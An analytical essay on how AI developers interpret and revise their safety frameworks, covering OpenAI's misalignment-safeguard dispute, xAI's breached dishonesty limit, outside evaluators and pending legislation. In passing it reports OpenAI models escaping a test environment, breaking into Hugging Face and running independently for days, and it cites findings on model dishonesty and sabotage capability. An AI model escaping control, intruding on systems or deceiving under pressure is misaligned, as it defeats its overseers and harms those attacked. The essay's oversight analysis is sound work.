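In April 2025 OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

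- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The exception loosened the policy, but OpenAI mentioned it when announcing the new framework. At the time, OpenAI did not think its models could pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. The exception also does not change the capability thresholds. For instance, OpenAI measures the High threshold in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model does not raise it.

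These conditions could still allow a large cut in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 30% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk would be the main obstacle, but OpenAI could argue that most attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If every company reasoned this way, one careless developer could lead the whole industry to lower its safeguards.

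Anthropic had excluded this argument in its 2023 policy by measuring the risk from its models against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Later versions of the policy added their own exception.

OpenAI's announcement did not make every change to its Preparedness Framework easy to find. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the framework's own list of changes because it was incomplete.

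### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

The new framework's cybersecurity rules first applied in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The model had succeeded in 80% of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

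For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires, among other safeguards, protection "against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. This means guarding against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI did not provide this protection at the required standard. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the protection only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction.

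The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework and thereby violating SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

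The framework's text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risks, and the next column lists the required safeguards without that condition. But OpenAI calls these safeguards "risk-specific", so a reader could infer that they apply only when the matching risk is present.

Two other passages favour the critics. One is a separate table in which OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. The cybersecurity rule would add little to this proposal if it also depended on autonomy.

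The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can make in such a report, so OpenAI could have followed the critics' reading and still argued that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. It would have had to set out its evidence and the remaining risk for its internal advisory group to assess. Under OpenAI's reading, its judgment that the model lacked this autonomy meant that no report was necessary.

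At least one reader had interpreted the rule as the critics did before any model triggered it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also had time to clarify the rule, because it had predicted in its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future".

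The evidence about autonomy was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for it. The company thought the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis, but the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because imperfect tests had not shown it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the extra protection even under its own reading.

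OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, which it admitted would not have been adequate for a report on internal risks. OpenAI had not found that the model tended to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model had low rates of deceptive behaviour but was highly capable of sabotage when told to do it.

The charge that OpenAI reinterpreted its rule is well founded. OpenAI announced the narrower reading when the model was ready, said it had intended that reading from the start, and avoided a standard its monitoring did not meet. Nobody outside the company can verify what it intended in April 2025. It is also unresolved whether OpenAI broke the law, and in February the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

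### After the Hugging Face break-in

The dispute returned in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

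The incident shows that OpenAI was right to plan for a model that could get past its technical controls. That makes the narrow reading in February look less prudent, even though the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

Johnston and others also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this but promised a technical report after its review. It was unclear from the public wording whether they were right, because one route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI tested for such an attack when it evaluated Astra a few weeks later.

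### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The charge against xAI requires much less interpretation. The framework xAI published on 20 August 2025 required a model's dishonesty rate to be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" for deployment (xAI, 2025). MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model otherwise states consistently.

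Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, using the same test as for the company's general model, Grok 4. xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention that it was above the company's own limit.

xAI's explanation was that the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not raise serious concerns. Yet the same document says that people could use it as a general chat model, and gives this as the reason for running the test. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with a model that acts on a user's computer. xAI had tested the model without the software that lets it do so, which makes the score a poor guide to how honest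 it would be while coding.

In the framework, xAI had described a possible exception for types of release whose expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular test, such as giving a model with hacking abilities to trusted defenders. In the model card, however, xAI did not use this exception or weigh the model's benefits against its dishonesty.

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model breached the limit xAI had set on MASK, a test xAI had also chosen. The breach may not have created much danger. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every biology, chemistry and hacking test that xAI reported.

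What xAI did next made the limit harder to apply and then removed it:

- In December 2025 xAI (2025) repeated the 50% limit word for word in a framework written to comply with California's law.
- In April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% for its new model and 43% for Grok 4, on a "modified version" of MASK. It did not explain the modification or give a new figure for Grok Code Fast 1.
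- In June 2026 xAI (2026) published a framework whose sections on weapons and loss of control no longer include numerical limits. Decisions now rest on an overall judgement of the evidence.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes another revised test, "MASK-Rectified". The changes may have improved the test, but readers can't compare the newer scores with the 71.9%. Dropping the limit may also have been reasonable if MASK was a poor measure. xAI could have argued this much more convincingly if it had dropped the limit before releasing a model that exceeded it.

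### Which charges hold

Gallagher also describes a dispute about when Google must run new tests. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety tests.

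A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. That is plausible, but Google's public statements don't settle it.

| Charge | Timing | How the company disclosed it | Safeguard at stake | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turned its replication limit into a warning | Before any model reached it | In a test report | Pause in training, ASL-3 | No; the critic withdrew it |
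| Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 | Seven months before Opus 4 | In a marked-up copy of the policy | Planning for the next level | Partly; it dropped the promise but had set thresholds |
| OpenAI may weaken safeguards if a rival is reckless | Before any High rating in biology or cybersecurity | In its announcement | Potentially any | Yes, but OpenAI was open about it |
| OpenAI narrowed a rule for GPT-5.3-Codex | After the results | In the system card | Protection against misalignment | Yes; the legal question is unresolved |
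| OpenAI's models had reached Critical by July 2026 | After the break-in | No direct answer | Halt in development | Public text can't settle it |
| xAI exceeded its dishonesty limit | After the result | It published the score but did not mention the limit | Holding back the model | Yes |
| Google did not retest Deep Think properly | After the performance gain | In replies to questions | New evaluations | Public text can't settle it |

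xAI's breach is the easiest to establish because the company published both a numerical limit and a score. A company with a vaguer policy, or one that publishes fewer results, is harder to catch. Critics who count only proven breaches will therefore tend to be hardest on companies that make clear promises.

### Thresholds that became stricter

Critics look for rules that companies have loosened, so we can't tell from their complaints how often companies tighten rules. Some of the documents they criticize also contain stricter rules.

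In April 2025 OpenAI moved AI self-improvement out of a broader category called model autonomy and into its own. A model now counts as High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI moved the rest of model autonomy, including long-range autonomy, to a list of abilities that needed more research, which helps explain why it had no firm threshold for autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list and dropped persuasion from the framework.

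The stricter rule on self-improvement required little at first. A High rating in that category calls for stronger security, but ten months later OpenAI still ruled out that rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies can tighten a rule fairly easily while no model is close to triggering it.

xAI tightened part of its framework after its breach. In August 2025 it had focused on weapons and cyberattacks that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the definition in California's law, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people and keeps the $1 billion figure. The law gave xAI a stricter definition of catastrophe, but xAI still chose its own test and limit for dishonesty.

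OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity is better evidence of restraint, because it came after the results and had real drawbacks. Heavy users of the model's riskier hacking abilities had to verify their identity, and OpenAI accepted that its filters would sometimes block harmless work. In a deliberately difficult test, only 24% of the answers its monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful.

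At the same launch, OpenAI was strict about misuse and lenient about misalignment. It had spent months building safeguards against misuse, while its internal monitoring was not yet good enough for a report on misalignment. Anthropic followed a similar pattern with Opus 4 at ASL-3 and ASL-4. These two examples strengthen Righetti's argument for building safeguards early, though they don't prove that companies interpret their thresholds according to which safeguards they have ready.

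## Outside testers and legal rules for the period before a new test exists

A company that interprets its own thresholds can favor the safeguards it already has, even unintentionally. Proposals to limit that freedom either set the rules before anyone knows the test results or give part of the decision to outsiders.

### Rules fixed before the results

Under a strict rule of this kind, the developer would name its tests before training a model, along with the score at which each test stops ruling out danger and the safeguards that apply from then on. If the model reaches that score, the safeguards start automatically. They end only when a harder test, which outside experts have accepted beforehand, rules out danger. The developer also has a deadline for producing that test.

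Parts of this have been used or have supporters. The precautionary rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to the automatic start. Righetti wants tests agreed in advance and trials on a regular schedule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that developers should set a required strength of safeguards for each danger threshold, leave a safety margin, and pause if they cannot meet that requirement. They also want companies to publish a reason for every change, so that outsiders can tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise.

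One study scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. But that company would score only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, compared with 75% on governance, which includes appointing a risk officer. No company has a good method for deciding which test score is dangerous.

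An automatic rule would need that method, starting with a definition of saturation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored below 50% but still beat the experts. Safeguards would start immediately if saturation meant beating the experts, but might not start for years if it meant scoring 90%. Unless someone else chose the definition, the developer would, and it could pick the one that suited it.

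Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives the main argument against setting fixed rules early. He compares companies' commitments to the first version of a software product, and argues that companies should release them quickly, look for flaws and improve them. Well-founded rules could take decades to develop, and premature ones could be badly designed. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they eventually settle the questions they list as open.

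A company can revise its rules often but apply each revision only to models it has not yet tested. This would let it learn from its mistakes without choosing a pass mark to fit a score. The practice would not have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI said it was explaining an old rule, not changing it. But OpenAI's case would have been harder to make if the company had also had to state, before testing, what evidence it would accept that a model lacked autonomy.

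Somebody has to decide what happens when the developer misses the deadline. If the safeguards lapse, the developer gains by being late. If they continue, a developer that tries but cannot build the test may have to keep them for years, which is tolerable for a narrow filter but much less so for a pause. The rule would also have to cover later models, since several may come out before a slow test is finished.

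According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for similar legislation, which would stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He argues that voluntary promises are not enough because one careless company could put everyone at risk. But a law that applied only to models shown to have crossed a threshold would do little when a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed one. Lawmakers would have to write the law to cover models for which the developer cannot rule this out.

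### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Amodei had proposed another check in September 2026. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

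Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

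These terms are much better than those METR used to get. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. The right to object also matters in practice, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November study.

METR's staff do not choose Anthropic's tests or decide which safeguards apply when a test saturates. But if they saw a test's pass mark before the test began, they could later tell the public whether it had changed, even if the questions had to stay secret. They could also report that a test had stopped being informative without waiting for the company to admit it.

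The outside check is weaker in biology, where saturation has caused the most trouble. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, is at the lowest. Evaluators at that level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

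Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. METR's study of Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. Six people working all year could complete about seven studies of that size. This is far short of an audit, but it would allow about one thorough investigation for each major model. The status of a saturated test would be a good subject for such an investigation.

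Independence is a harder problem, because the company still picks its evaluator. METR has removed part of the conflict of interest. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models, so it depends on their goodwill. The Gujarat auditors reported more honestly under a system that also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, and no AI company has agreed to give up that choice.

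### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff tell them |
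| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run; OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

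Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

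Critics compared this with the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main criticism, that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can see, is consistent with the published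 terms.

Limits like these can weaken the findings as well as delay them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. If assessors find nothing, six weeks of testing gives less reassurance than a year would.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that none covers the job Amodei put first, checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The agreements also don't give anyone outside OpenAI the task of deciding whether a biology or hacking test is out of date. Transluce's review of the alignment tests comes closest to that. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, whose topics would include how test results affect decisions to release models.

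OpenAI says the agreements also support its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and several technology companies signed in September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company must have an outside auditor or evaluator check its controls, but the accord names no common auditor or standard method. The accord also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said companies had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

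### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine for one violation is about half the cost of the biology trial, so the fine alone would not persuade a company to run such a trial.

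The law requires developers to follow their own written frameworks but doesn't specify which tests to use, so the state has little to enforce if a developer promises nothing specific about saturated tests. A developer that materially changes its framework must, however, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes changes more visible and gives critics a dated text to examine, even if the justification is poor.

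Even that may not cover the policy people have been reading. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He worries that companies will write one document for the law and another for their real decisions. A company can have good reasons to keep ambitious aims out of a document it can be fined for violating, but then the law does not hold the company to those aims.

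California also sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could notice that a company had relied on a saturated test, but several new models might come out between audits.

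The European Union sets more detailed expectations for how companies test. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and a record of how and why a framework has changed. A company would struggle to defend an old quiz as state of the art if a better test were available. But when every available test has saturated, the best one may satisfy the Code without ruling out danger. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not specifying what "appropriate" means.

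### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give the US government more direct control over AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ in what would happen to a model that nobody could show to be safe or dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Unresolved doubt would therefore tend to delay release, as it does under the precautionary rule, although the regulator could still approve a model on weak evidence.

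Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which she introduced in July with Representative Jay Obernolte, would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a risk would be very hard to show from a saturated test, so uncertainty about the danger would favour the developer.

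The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or public use. The other two bills leave testing to independent organisations. SAFE would also require models to meet government standards and allow CAISI, a federal AI centre, to enforce limits on how fast their abilities grow. Such limits could give test-builders more time without anyone first having to prove that a particular model was dangerous, though CAISI would still need a way to measure growth.

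The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons would become 32 times as long in that period. The regulator would then need tests for models far more capable than those the act's drafters had in mind.

### Two weeks, six weeks or ninety days

Waiting periods are simpler because they start regardless of test results. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of this kind, lasting 60 to 90 days, for every frontier developer,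 and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend it.

He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and give people time to study it. Fourteen days is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to build new ones. Ninety days would have covered OpenAI's hacking tests for Astra, or the biology trial's laboratory sessions, but not the year of work around those sessions. A waiting period could therefore be long enough for a hard test if the laboratory, staff and method were ready before the model was.

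How much the wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finishes one every 76 days, about the gap between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model for 62 days. A 60-day wait would leave them only 16 days, and a 90-day wait would keep them always at least one model behind. The longer waits would make a real difference, while Anthropic's shorter one looks more like a trial of the idea.

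The wait also covers only one danger. It keeps a model out of capabilities research, but by itself it would not stop a company from selling a model whose biology tests had saturated. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which addresses the danger of misuse more directly. That pause ends when Anthropic decides its detection is good enough.

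According to Mathur, Anthropic also used the six-week delay to strengthen security and alignment, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it, but the company could use the time to prepare tests and agree on pass marks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

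Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the rest if they could see training schedules and records of how staff used each model.

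Rivals may not wait for a new test. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, argues in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. Amodei estimates that American companies are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could use up at most half of a six-month lead, and probably less because other work would continue. But the wait would recur with each major model. A law would remove the disadvantage of waiting among American companies, which is one reason Amodei wants it.

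### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that incumbents with many lawyers would write, shutting out new competitors. Freedom Bunker also reports his objection that Amodei explains at length how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called the September plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

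The rules burden some companies more than others. New York's revenue threshold exempts small companies, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version of FRONTIER put the lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' AI. Argil would probably have little to fear from either. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI has more reason to worry, because it might have to pay for trials and secure laboratories before its models earned much revenue.

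Incumbents can also benefit from weak rules. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The draft is better evidence of self-interest than Amodei's call for a waiting period, which would slow his own company too. In his November essay he asked for a stronger law, opposed broad limits on what states can do, and said that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

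Tests are especially vulnerable to capture by developers, because the people who understand the tests best often work for developers or depend on them for access. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by having someone other than the developers choose the evaluators, and by requiring the evaluators to publish their reasons for each pass mark. The White House accord does neither. Its signatories choose their own auditors, can keep the results private, and meet regularly to agree on the standards they will follow.
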